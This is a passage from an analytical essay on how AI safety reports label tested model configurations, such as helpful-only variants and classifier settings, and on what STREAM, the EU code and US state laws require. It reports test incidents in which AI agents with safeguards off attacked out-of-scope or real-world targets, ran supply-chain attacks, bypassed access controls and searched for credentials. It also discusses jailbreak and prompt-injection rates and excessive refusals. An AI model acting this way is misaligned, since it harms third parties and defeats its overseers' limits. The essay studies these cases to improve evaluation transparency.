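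xAI's card for Grok 4 separates results for the API from results for the web version, which matters for the same reason. Because Grok 4's refusals depended so heavily on the refusal policy in its system prompt, an API score obtained with that policy applies to a business customer only if the policy remains in the prompt alongside the customer's own instructions.

### Who is asking, and who is refusing

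With GPT-6 Astra, the configuration can depend on the user. OpenAI trained the model so that it can refuse more conservatively, and across a broader range of dual-use subjects, for people the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people can therefore send the same request to the same model and get different answers even if no classifier intervenes. By contrast, the less restrictive version for approved biology organisations has a separate name, GPT-Rosalind-6.

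Astra's adjustable boundary creates a problem for outside testers. A tester who sends hundreds of dangerous questions from an ordinary account looks much like a high-risk user. If OpenAI flagged the account partway through, the later questions would go to a stricter configuration than the earlier ones, and the tester might report the combined result as Astra's refusal rate.

In its 2025 *Nature* paper on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek reported safety results with and without an external risk-control system, which checks conversations against a list of keywords and has a second model review the matches. DeepSeek judged R1 to be moderately safe by itself, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and much safer with the system. The better result applies to DeepSeek's own service, while the moderate one applies to anyone who runs the downloaded weights without adding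 a filter.

This difference also affects public rankings. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones on the same subjects, with more weight on the refusals. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques. The index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

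Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own APIs and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to simulate what a motivated person could get from each. The method is fair for that purpose, because such a person can leave the classifier off an open model but not off a closed one. But it favours closed models when used to compare the models themselves, because their scores can include help from filters. R1, for example, would be tested without the risk-control system that protects DeepSeek's own users.

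Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model. Suppose two models each score 95% on refusing harmful requests, but the API blocks 60% of the requests to the first model, which refuses another 35% itself, while the API blocks only 5% of the requests to the second, which refuses another 90%. If someone stole the weights and ran the models without the API, the second would probably refuse far more than the first until the thief trained the refusals away. The distinction also helps developers find out why a product rejects too many harmless questions. If a classifier is the cause, they can adjust it without retraining the model.

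An API can make it easy to record whether a classifier or the model refused a request. When a classifier blocks a request to Anthropic's Fable 5 and fallback is off, the response includes a structured reason, whereas a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text. Automatic fallback makes refusals harder to count, because the classifier may block a request that the older fallback model then also refuses. Testers have to decide whether to count that as a classifier block or a model refusal, and should report their choice.

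### The UK institute's Astra test

Some independent evaluators turn classifiers off on purpose. In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people's systems rely on. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that the institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, and that the open-source maintainers Astra targeted were simulated.

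Press accounts give two different figures. The Next Web (September 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other figure is 60 of 499 runs, or 12.0%. The 29.2% can't be a share of the same 499 runs, because no whole number out of 499 rounds to it. The smallest equal samples that would produce both 29.2% and 6.3% are 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol.

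The 29.2% is Astra's own completion rate, while 60 of 499 probably pools a larger set of runs, perhaps from several models or versions of the task. The 29.2% is the figure to use for comparing Astra with Sol because there is a matching figure for Sol. If the samples were as small as 48, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. That would still be reasonable evidence of a difference, but not a precise estimate of its size.

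In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra kept to its authorised target far more reliably than Sol on difficult or impossible tasks. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. Socket reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, and adds that Astra searched for credentials more often. Socket accepts that Astra behaved better in those settings, but not that the model will reliably stay within scope everywhere.

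Both sets of results could be right. Most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, so its rate of serious flags can be very low on those tasks and high in a test where an attack would help it finish. The tasks differed as well as the safeguards, so comparing the results can't show what the classifiers contribute.

### The 122 runs in July

The institute's other test, a capture-the-flag exercise in July 2026, caused real incidents. Agents had to break into three connected simulated environments. According to OpenAI, the institute turned off the model's cyber classifiers to measure its underlying capability, and gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. The prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope.

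Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs across several models, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. OpenAI refers to 19 events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The two totals are compatible because one run could include several events. About 8% of runs were affected, and dividing 19 by 122 would give almost twice that share. Mythos 5 accounted for most of the events. The 8% combines all the models and depends on how many runs each one had, so it is not a rate for either Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

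The programmer Simon Willison is not at all surprised by the outcome, because the institute had removed the classifiers and connected the agents to the open internet. The internet access was deliberate, so the agents did not break out of a sandbox. His point is a fair criticism of the containment, but it doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since an agent with internet access and no classifier can still respect the limits of its task, and in most of the runs the agents apparently did. How much the models are to blame depends on how clearly the prompt set those limits. OpenAI refers to the institute's "intended authorization boundary", which could imply that the boundary was less clear to the agents than to the institute, though OpenAI has an interest in that reading.

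According to SecurityBrief UK, the institute urged caution in interpreting the incident and stressed that the configurations were not commercially available and did not reflect ordinary public use. If a member of the public had given Fable 5 the same exercise, its cyber classifiers should have triggered and switched them to Opus 4.8, so the 8% can't be read as the chance that a public product will attack somebody. The 29.2% for Astra can't be read that way either.

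Anthropic's trusted partners may have had a version of Mythos 5 fairly close to the "not commercially available" one the institute used, because Anthropic had lifted the relevant safeguards for them. Company staff can also work with models that lack the public safeguards. The results are a much more direct warning for these groups, although monitoring and tighter limits on internet access could still make their situation safer than the test conditions.

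Public users also have some reason for concern, because cyber classifiers look for potentially harmful cyber work and may miss an agent that oversteps its permissions during an ordinary programming job. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, the cases flagged for Astra included bypassing an application's access controls. The UK tests can't show how often Astra would do this in the public product. To measure how much protection the classifiers add, the institute would have to repeat the runs with them switched on, this time without access to real targets.

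## What reviews of published reports found

Readers usually have to rely on the developer's own account to learn which configuration produced a score. Several groups have checked, mostly in 2025, how much developers disclose. Newer models have since replaced the ones they looked at, but some of the same labelling problems appear in reports from 2026.

### A survey of six developers

For their March 2025 paper, Bowen and colleagues read the safety reports of six developers to see whether each had tested its models with safeguards, without them, or both. Only OpenAI had clearly done both.

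| Developer and model | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes, with figures | Yes, with figures |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, from "low-refusal" versions | None |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None | Yes, but no refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen 2 | None | A brief test of compliance with harmful requests |
| DeepSeek, V3 | None | None |

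The reviewers read selected reports without a scoring scheme and were arguing for paired results, but anyone with the reports can check their claims. Anthropic and Google had made opposite choices, so comparing their results meant comparing ability with willingness. Anthropic could argue that its models lacked a dangerous capability, but gave no evidence on how the finished models handled dangerous requests. Google could say that its models refused more often, but not what they could do if they stopped refusing.

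### Three reports graded against a checklist

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, the proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. For most tests, two of them graded separately and recorded the passages that supported each grade. The Gemini report had only one initial grader, for lack of time. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment.

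Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and the other seven were met by none. The reports met fewer criteria for any individual test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory-protocol test and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological threats. For their best-documented tests, the Claude 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

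Two of the criteria concern the configuration: which model version the developer tested and which safeguards were active. Reed and colleagues grade both for each test in a chart and a spreadsheet, but their discussion concentrates on other gaps. None of the three reports included example questions, a full description of elicitation, or a concrete account of what results would have changed the conclusion. The total scores are a poor measure of configuration labelling, because a test could score 11 without meeting either configuration criterion, or meet both and fail nearly all the others.

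One of their case studies shows that even a correct label may not be enough to interpret a result. OpenAI reported that o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a virology test, and stated that it had used a version with one right answer per question. SecureBio later gave both models the harder version, which requires selecting every right answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement. A reader who knew the format but not how much it affected scores would have missed that improvement, and the same can happen with a configuration label when there is no second score to compare.

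The study covers only one report per company, and the authors chose companies that were already among the most open. It also leaves out red-teaming and uplift trials, although the Opus 4.6 card shows that the configuration can be hard to establish for those too. All three authors helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently. Their overall impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time, but they did not measure this.

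### Broader comparisons, and what has changed

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared eight developers. Among other things, it recorded whether each one ran its final safety tests on the version it released. It credited four with doing so for biological and chemical risks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It noted that Meta claimed to have tested Llama 4 for help with biological and chemical weapons but disclosed neither the scope nor the methods of the tests.

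A yes in the column for "the same version" may confirm that the developer used the right snapshot, but it can't show which safeguards were active for a particular score. According to the entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested the released version and also used helpful-only variants. Both can be true, but Anthropic did not release those variants. The GPT-5 card similarly includes SecureBio's results from a helpful-only variant.

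*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that, of 100 model cards, more than 90% included technical categories of information, while often fewer than half included safety-critical ones. The review counted only whether a category was present, so a card could count as having safety information even if its safety section never named a configuration. The share of cards with well-labelled safety results is presumably lower.

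The blog ailabwatch makes a different complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, one that better labels wouldn't fix. OpenAI reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet concluded that the model was below the company's high-risk threshold without explaining how the results supported this. The configuration still matters here, because if refusals had lowered those scores, the conclusion would be even harder to defend.

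Nobody seems to have repeated the STREAM grading for the cards of 2026, so the evidence of change comes from the cards themselves. Anthropic has replaced "low-refusal" with more explicit descriptions of its snapshots, and now commits to naming the configuration in each section. DeepSeek, which had reported no safety tests for V3, published results for R1 with and without its external filter. In several sections of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI states whether safeguards were off. For its tests of agents in realistic workplaces, it reports results with and without the safeguard, a policy that tells the agent when to ask for the user's approval.

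| Rate of misaligned outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With it, the default for users | 8.0% | 3.0% |

This is far better than most of what Bowen and colleagues found. But developers often put the label at the start of a section, so it is easily lost when someone copies a number into a headline or chart.

### What outside evaluators could test

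Independent evaluators rarely supplied the missing configuration either. Bowen and colleagues found that these evaluators mostly tested post-mitigation models through an API, as METR did with o1-preview, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and suspect that developers had not given them anything else. As a result, hardly anyone outside the companies could check what a model would do without its safeguards.

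Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that if an evaluator can use only the commercial product, the product's safeguards may stop them before they reach the limit of the model's ability, and rate limits may prevent enough runs for a statistically sound result. The paper sorts access by how deeply an evaluator can examine the model, how much information the developer provides and how long the evaluator has, but it does not grade reports.

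An evaluator's depth of access doesn't determine which model configuration they test. Someone with black-box access can only send requests and read the replies, but the developer can still let them query a helpful-only model with the classifiers off. Someone with access to a model's internal activity might be examining the safety-trained version. An evaluator's report therefore needs to state both the depth of access and the configuration.

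Access to a helpful-only model is risky because a malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage such risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, audit trails and confidentiality agreements. These measures could plausibly work against a dishonest evaluator, but they would be less effective against a model that attacks outside systems during a test, as happened in July 2026.

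The gap has narrowed for some evaluators. SecureBio has tested helpful-only versions of OpenAI models, and the UK institute has worked with classifiers off, but testing time remains short. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison for how often Astra mentioned being tested. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

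### Four misleading labels

Meta's report on Llama 3.1 did not specify which configuration Meta tested. According to Bowen and colleagues, Meta's public account of its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was a single sentence stating that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". This result is fairly reassuring if Meta used a helpful-only variant, but if it used the safety-trained model, refusals could have produced the result. For example, if full help would raise users' success by 10 points but the model refused to help half of the users, who then gained nothing, the measured uplift would be about 5 points, which a small trial could easily miss.

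The omission is serious because Meta published the weights. Bowen and colleagues found that Llama 3 models retrained to comply refused far less and kept their accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions. Meta's sentence is about its 405-billion-parameter model, and there is no obvious reason to think this model's refusals were harder to remove.

In CyberSecEval 3, a set of cybersecurity tests, Meta misleadingly labeled some models "without guardrails", though they still refused some requests. Meta may have meant only that it had switched off external filters, such as Llama Guard. A reader who took the phrase to mean a helpful-only variant would assume the scores showed what the models could do unrestrained, but refusals may have lowered those scores. Readers could make the same mistake with Anthropic's 2026 description of Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards".

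For Gemini 1.5, the configuration was clear enough, but the results could not support a conclusion about capability. Google tested only post-mitigation models for dangerous capabilities, and it reported in its card that refusals had become more frequent. A low score could therefore mean that the model didn't know the answer or declined to give it. At the time, Google's Vertex AI service also let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restrictions on the training data, which Bowen and colleagues say made the safeguards trivial to remove. Those customers could have obtained a model that Google's published tests did not describe. The model may have been fairly weak, since it got only 45% on the chemistry questions that it almost never refused, but that evidence came from the outside researchers, not Google.

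When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, readers noticed that the model described in its system card often did worse than the earlier o1-preview. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi argues that this was because OpenAI had largely tested a different checkpoint from the one it released. He realised this only after drafting a review of the card as if it described o1.

OpenAI's account comes from posts by an employee known as Roon. He wrote that some of the benchmarks, including the company's dangerous-capability evaluations, used an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well, and that the released o1 was better in every meaningful way. He said he was not sure why OpenAI hadn't communicated this better, but that fast progress meant more cards to write. He added that these evaluations were meant to certify that models are not dangerous, not to show off their abilities.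 thezvi asked the company which results described the released model and had received no substantive answer two days later.

Roon's posts confirm the problem for some of the tests. thezvi only inferred that it affected most of the card, and he was unsure which version some of the outside testers had used. Roon's defence doesn't help much, because certifying that a model is safe requires testing a version at least as capable as the one being released, and by Roon's own account OpenAI had tested a weaker one. thezvi assumed that the overall risk ratings would hold for the final model, though he wouldn't have been surprised if one or two were too low.

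Bowen and colleagues praised this same card for its paired results. OpenAI was unusually open about which safeguards were active but did not identify the snapshot.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's 48% and GPT-6 Astra's 0%

In its September 2026 launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Readers can't tell from that sentence whether Astra had safeguards. If it did, they might account for some or all of the difference.

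The test uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into software to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI planted a second, easier target in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. The system card says that this whole group of tests ran without the system-level safeguards, and its description of this test repeats that the cyber safeguards were off. Both models therefore seem to have run under the same conditions, so the improvement is due to the model.

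The exact figure for Sol is less settled:

| Where OpenAI reports it | What it counts | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Going beyond the authorised target | 48.2% | 0% |
| Card, original test | A substantial attack on the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Card, updated test | An attempt to exploit it | 59.6% | 0% |
| Card, updated test | A successful exploit | 53.0% | 0% |

The card's figures are for maximum reasoning effort. The announcement says its scores are the highest at any effort, so its 48.2% probably comes from a different run or a different way of counting. None of this changes the comparison with Astra.

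A model could also score zero by refusing to attempt the problems. Astra captured the legitimate target in 1.3% of cases, so it attempted at least some of them. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that the task was deliberately impossible, so it is unclear whether it would behave as well when that possibility did not come up. OpenAI says the zero score does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings.

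The UK institute's simulations give a reason for that caution. According to the card, Astra alone carried out the 60 supply-chain attacks in 499 runs. The instructions in those runs didn't mention whether internet access was allowed. When the institute ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 attacks in 500 runs.

OpenAI's other results show how much a real mismatch could have distorted the comparison. OpenAI reports results from a computer-use safety test with and without Auto-review, a second model that checks risky commands before they run. Without Auto-review, the rates are 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra, a ratio of about nine. With it, they are 4.3% and 1.8%, a ratio of 2.4. Comparing Sol without Auto-review to Astra with it would have given a ratio of about 12.

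One comparison in the card may have this problem. In Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests, a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra had an attack success rate of 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. The passage does not give Sol's configuration, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model rather than the safeguards.

The announcement also mixes configurations within a single column, labelled "Claude Fable 5.1". The 30.4% on ExploitGym comes from Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. The 58.1% on a health benchmark includes Opus 5's answers to questions that Anthropic's service refused. OpenAI left Fable out of three science tests because Fable refused most of the questions. OpenAI discloses all of this in footnotes, but anyone who copied only the column would attribute several systems' scores to one product.

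### A trend line that joins two configurations

The error is easiest to make when a chart covers several generations of models. Suppose a developer has released three models, and each has two scores on a dangerous task, one with safeguards and one without (the "helpful-only" score). An analyst can find only the helpful-only scores for the first two models and only the safeguarded score for the third, and plots all three as one line.

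| | Helpful-only variant | Safeguarded system | Analyst's chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Model 2 | 45% | 15% | 45% |
| Model 3 | 60% | 10% | 10% |

The underlying capability rose by 15 points with each model and the safeguards improved steadily, but on the analyst's chart the danger appears to peak with Model 2 and then collapse. A straight line fitted to the chart's three points predicts about 8% for the next model, whereas the helpful-only scores predict 75%. If the analyst had instead found safeguarded scores for the first two models and a helpful-only score for the third, the chart would have run from 20% to 15% to 60% and looked like a sudden leap in capability. Drawing a separate line for each configuration, with a gap where a score is missing, avoids these errors.

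## What reporting standards and laws ask developers to state

An analyst can plot each configuration separately only if developers state which configuration produced each score. STREAM has the most specific requirements, but it is voluntary and covers only one kind of test. The European Union's code of practice calls for much of the same information, mostly for the regulator, while the American state laws require only summaries.

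### The two STREAM criteria

McCaslin and colleagues published version 1 of STREAM in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Each of its 28 criteria has a minimum requirement worth half a point, and most have a further requirement for the full point. Criterion 3(i) covers the model version and criterion 3(ii) covers the safeguards.

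| What the reader needs to know | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did the developer test? | Name the versions, and label each test with the one it used | Nothing further |
| Was it the released model? | State whether any tested version was identical to the deployed one | If none was, estimate the difference in capability |
| Which safeguards were active? | State whether each version had the full deployed set or a reduced one, and list the safeguards active in each test | Nothing further |
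| Did testers try to get past them? | State whether they tried, or whether they used only a version with its safeguards reduced | Describe how rigorous the attempts were, or explain why there were none |
| Did refusals affect the result? | Nothing | Disclose how far they did, for example by giving the number of questions refused |

A developer may describe its versions once, near the front of the report, but must then label every test with the version used. For some Opus 4.6 results, Anthropic reported the best score from several snapshots without naming the snapshot, which would not meet this requirement.

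The standard calls for an estimate of the capability difference for helpful-only variants as well as early snapshots. Developers can run a benchmark on both versions or give a brief qualitative description of how the training differed and its probable effect. If the o1 system card had included Roon's later explanation about the earlier checkpoint, it would have met most of the requirements for full credit on the tests concerned.

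STREAM includes a sample answer for each criterion, and the one for versions shows how easily a label can be ambiguous. It identifies two versions of an invented model, Apex 2.7, by date and time, which is a good idea because a product can keep its name while its weights change. But one date puts the day first (15/12/2024) and another puts the month first (1/20/2025), so the date of the pre-mitigation version, 1/11/2024, could be 1 November or 11 January. It is presumably 1 November, since the sample calls that version "near-final", but readers shouldn't have to infer the date from other details.

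The developer has to list the safeguards that were in place, such as refusal training, content classifiers or unlearning (training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model). A phrase like "without production safeguards" would not meet the minimum by itself, because readers could not tell which safeguards remained.

The requirement to report bypass attempts matters most when the tested model can refuse. In the sample answer, a fictional company tried 47 jailbreaks, 39 ways around its content filter and three methods of recovering unlearned knowledge. This took 240 person-hours over six weeks. The company spent another 12 hours on a test that had drawn many refusals. These figures help a reader judge whether a real attacker would put in more effort.

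The standard is weaker on refusals. It does not specify whether developers should count refused questions or refused attempts, and it does not require them to say whether graders marked refusals as failures. Neither criterion mentions fallback, so a developer could list "content classifiers" among the active safeguards without adding that an older model answered the questions they blocked.

STREAM requires developers to name the configuration they tested, but they can meet both criteria in full while publishing a result for only one configuration. McCaslin and colleagues think developers should ideally test models both with and without safeguards, and a separate criterion, 4(iii), covers results under different test conditions, such as different levels of safeguards. A developer that ran no such tests can still meet that criterion's minimum by saying so, and can earn full credit by explaining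 why.

Version 1 is for chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues say it would be fairly straightforward to extend it to fields such as cybersecurity. They also say many of its criteria should matter for red-teaming and uplift trials, though meeting them would not be sufficient there. Reed and colleagues described version 1 as the current version in October 2025, and no later version seems to have replaced it. Several of the most confusing labels of 2026 were attached to cyber, prompt-injection and behavioural tests, which version 1 does not cover.

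STREAM also assesses only the reporting, so a report can comply fully even if the evaluation was badly designed, as long as it gives outsiders enough information to notice the flaws. That information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for explaining its configurations in a blog post or a separate paper.

### Guidance from government institutes

Some government institutes that evaluate AI models have begun to publish advice on reporting. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a 2026 post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), is addressed to everyone who evaluates models, including developers, government agencies and independent researchers. It recommends that they state the version of the model or system they tested and any other settings that could affect the results, such as the system prompt and the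 temperature (which controls how random the model's answers are). The aim is to let others replicate the test or work out whether the result applies to their own use of the model.

The Canadian post does not mention helpful-only variants or list active safeguards among the settings. A classifier that blocks a fifth of the questions is clearly a setting that affects the results, so an evaluator who followed the advice carefully would include it. But an evaluator filling in a form could easily give only the version, temperature and system prompt and think that was enough.

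In other respects the post goes beyond STREAM's two criteria. It recommends that evaluators explain whom the test is meant to represent, such as an ordinary user, a specialist or someone trying hundreds of phrasings to get a forbidden answer. This is close to stating which risk question the result answers. The post also warns that a language model used to count refusals may systematically misclassify answers, which would skew the results. It recommends that people check a sample of the answers and that evaluators disclose how much checking was done. A label that gives a refusal count should therefore also explain how the evaluator obtained it.

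ISED published the post as part of a series by the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government institutes from several countries. The network's best-practice document on automated evaluations, released in July (NAAIMES, 2026), excludes safeguard testing, red-teaming and the interpretation of results. It also excludes refusal tests, even when they are automated. This narrower scope keeps the document manageable, but it leaves out the tests for which the state of the safeguards matters most.

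In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a unit for AI testing, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmarks (AI 800-2). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the first public draft until 31 March 2026. The Canadian post describes its proposals as consistent with the draft, and NAAIMES refers evaluators to it for advice on testing agents, including how to design scaffolds and configure sandboxes.

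CAISI also has a template for evaluation reports. ISED cites it as an example and expects such templates to become more common, but warns that an overly rigid format could encourage gaming. That is a fair concern about scores, which a developer can improve by choosing favourable conditions. It seems less serious for a field listing the safeguards that were on, because a developer could game that only by filling it in falsely or vaguely.

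### The European code

The EU's AI Act sets obligations for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool for meeting them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can also show compliance by other means, and the Commission's enforcement actions, including requests for information and access to models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

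The rules on configurations are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies only to the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that five to 15 companies would be subject to it. Each company that signs has to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report when it puts a model on the market. The report must contain the system prompt and describe the versions on the market or in use, including how their safeguards and risks differ. The chapter defines "use" to include use by the developer, so this requirement should cover the versions that staff work with, which often get little coverage in public system cards.

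The second draft of the code, as Bowen and colleagues quoted it in early 2025, would have required developers to compare a model's risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations". They welcomed this but warned that later drafts might drop it. The final text keeps the requirement in looser wording, calling for a comparison of the risks "with safety and security mitigations implemented and with the model fully elicited".

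A fully elicited model may still have safeguards. The code's appendix on elicitation requires developers to use state-of-the-art techniques, which can include fine-tuning, and to match the skill of the attackers they are worried about. A developer could do this with a helpful-only variant, or might try to do it by jailbreaking the safety-trained model as well as it could. With the second approach, any remaining refusals would lower the estimate. The comparison is also between risks, so a developer could arguably make it in words.

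A stricter item in the same list requires developers to provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, explain how they elicited the model, and show how scores compare across model versions and evaluation settings. They also have to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If refusals were common, some would probably show up in the samples.

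According to the chapter's glossary, when the code refers to a "model" in risk assessment, it generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. A company therefore can't assess only the filtered product and claim to have assessed the model.

The code says that evaluation teams should get "the model version(s) with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as a helpful-only version "if it exists", so a developer does not have to build one. The same terms apply to independent evaluators, whom a company must generally involve unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. The access also has to be appropriate to the evaluation, and developers may take security risks into account. The code describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations,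 far more than the three days that the UK institute had with a snapshot of Opus 4.6.

The company does not have to publish most of this information. The AI Office receives the report with no redactions except those that national security laws require. The company must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary can leave out sensitive commercial information and needs only high-level descriptions of the safeguards and the risk assessment's results. The AI Office may therefore know exactly which configuration produced a score even when readers of the system card do not.

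### American state laws

In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms. Bowen and colleagues point out that the bill did not explicitly require results from before and after mitigation, although a board it would have created might have added this in guidance. They conclude that such a requirement is politically feasible but is not guaranteed unless legislators write it into the law.

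California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law does not require them to state which model configuration produced each result, so a developer could summarise a weapons test without stating whether the model was able to refuse.

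SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A prosecutor might be able to argue that a developer made a misleading statement by presenting a filtered product's score as evidence of what the model's weights could do, but the developer could much more easily defend leaving the configuration vague.

New York's RAISE Act appears to take the same approach, because legislators amended it to follow California's law closely. The version they passed in June 2025 was stricter about records, requiring developers to keep enough detail about their tests for a third party to replicate the procedure. Those records would have had to include the configuration, because replicating a test requires knowing which version to use and which safeguards to turn on. But the bill would not have required developers to state the configuration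 beside each published score.

### Objections to disclosure

A developer can state which configuration it tested, for example that the classifiers were off, without publishing the score, or publish the score without stating the configuration. Objections to fuller disclosure usually don't separate the two, and most apply mainly to publishing results or to running the additional tests that would produce them.

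A rule that requires only a label does not lead anyone to create a new helpful-only variant, which some object is dangerous to keep because someone could steal it or it could cause damage during a test. The largest developers already make such variants for their own tests, so for them the danger exists whether or not they disclose it. Bowen and colleagues argue that good security and restricted access can contain the risk, but the Hugging Face incident weakened that argument.

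The objection is stronger against a rule requiring every developer to publish results for a model without safeguards, because a smaller company might have to build a variant that it could not protect. The European code's qualifier "if it exists" seems a sensible way to address that problem. The objection is weak for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the model can make such a variant.

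A second objection is that attackers could use exact scores to learn which model is worth stealing or which safeguard is weakest. Bowen and colleagues propose that companies at least report whether a model crossed each capability threshold. Where publishing the details would be dangerous, companies would give the full methods and results to a government institute, which would write a summary for the public model card. STREAM similarly lets developers leave out sensitive details without losing credit if they confirm that they gave those details to an independent party, and the party provides a statement about them. ISED would give the public less information than trusted institutions, and would give developers whatever they need to fix a vulnerability.

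These are reasonable ways to handle sensitive scores, but they make it more important to label the configuration. Meta's one-sentence result for Llama 3.1 gave no score that could help an attacker, but it also omitted the configuration, so it told other readers very little. If a government institute vouches for a result, its statement should identify the configuration too.

Just naming a safeguard could occasionally help an attacker, and Anthropic briefly hid one of Fable 5's safeguards for this reason. A developer in that position could say that a further, undisclosed safeguard was active and give the details to an outside evaluator. Readers would then at least know not to treat the score as a measurement of the unrestricted model.

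The remaining objection is about time. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that companies write model reports on aggressive commercial schedules, and they designed STREAM so that safety teams would mostly write down what they already do. They found that many criteria take only a few sentences to answer. How much extra work disclosure involves depends on what a rule requires:

| Requirement | Extra work |
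|---|---|
| Name the version and the active safeguards | A few sentences, once someone has checked the test logs |
| Count the refusals | A search through the answers, with people checking a sample |
| Estimate the difference from the released model | At most one more benchmark, since a short description will do |
| Publish results for a second configuration | A repeat of the whole evaluation |

Checking the logs is worthwhile because even careful testers can be wrong about which configuration they ran, as Gray Swan was in some of its Claude tests. The last requirement is by far the most expensive. Repeating a multiple-choice benchmark may take an afternoon of computing, but repeating an uplift trial means recruiting another group of experts for several days.

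It would therefore be reasonable to require the first three for every published safety result and the fourth only for models that may have dangerous capabilities. ISED says more generally that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk. Bowen and colleagues would go further and have the finished model's refusals tested even when the underlying model is harmless. A regulator could accept their reasons and still begin with the label, which takes so little effort to add that a developer would struggle to justify leaving it out.

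### A label for an invented model

Suppose a company releases a model called Tern 3 and wants to report a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The label below covers STREAM's two criteria and adds the risk question.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | 200 written-answer questions, five attempts at each |
| Version | Tern 3 helpful-only variant, saved on 14 September 2026 |
| Relation to the released model | Made by training the released weights further to comply. On a harmless chemistry test, the variant scored 71% and the released model 74% |
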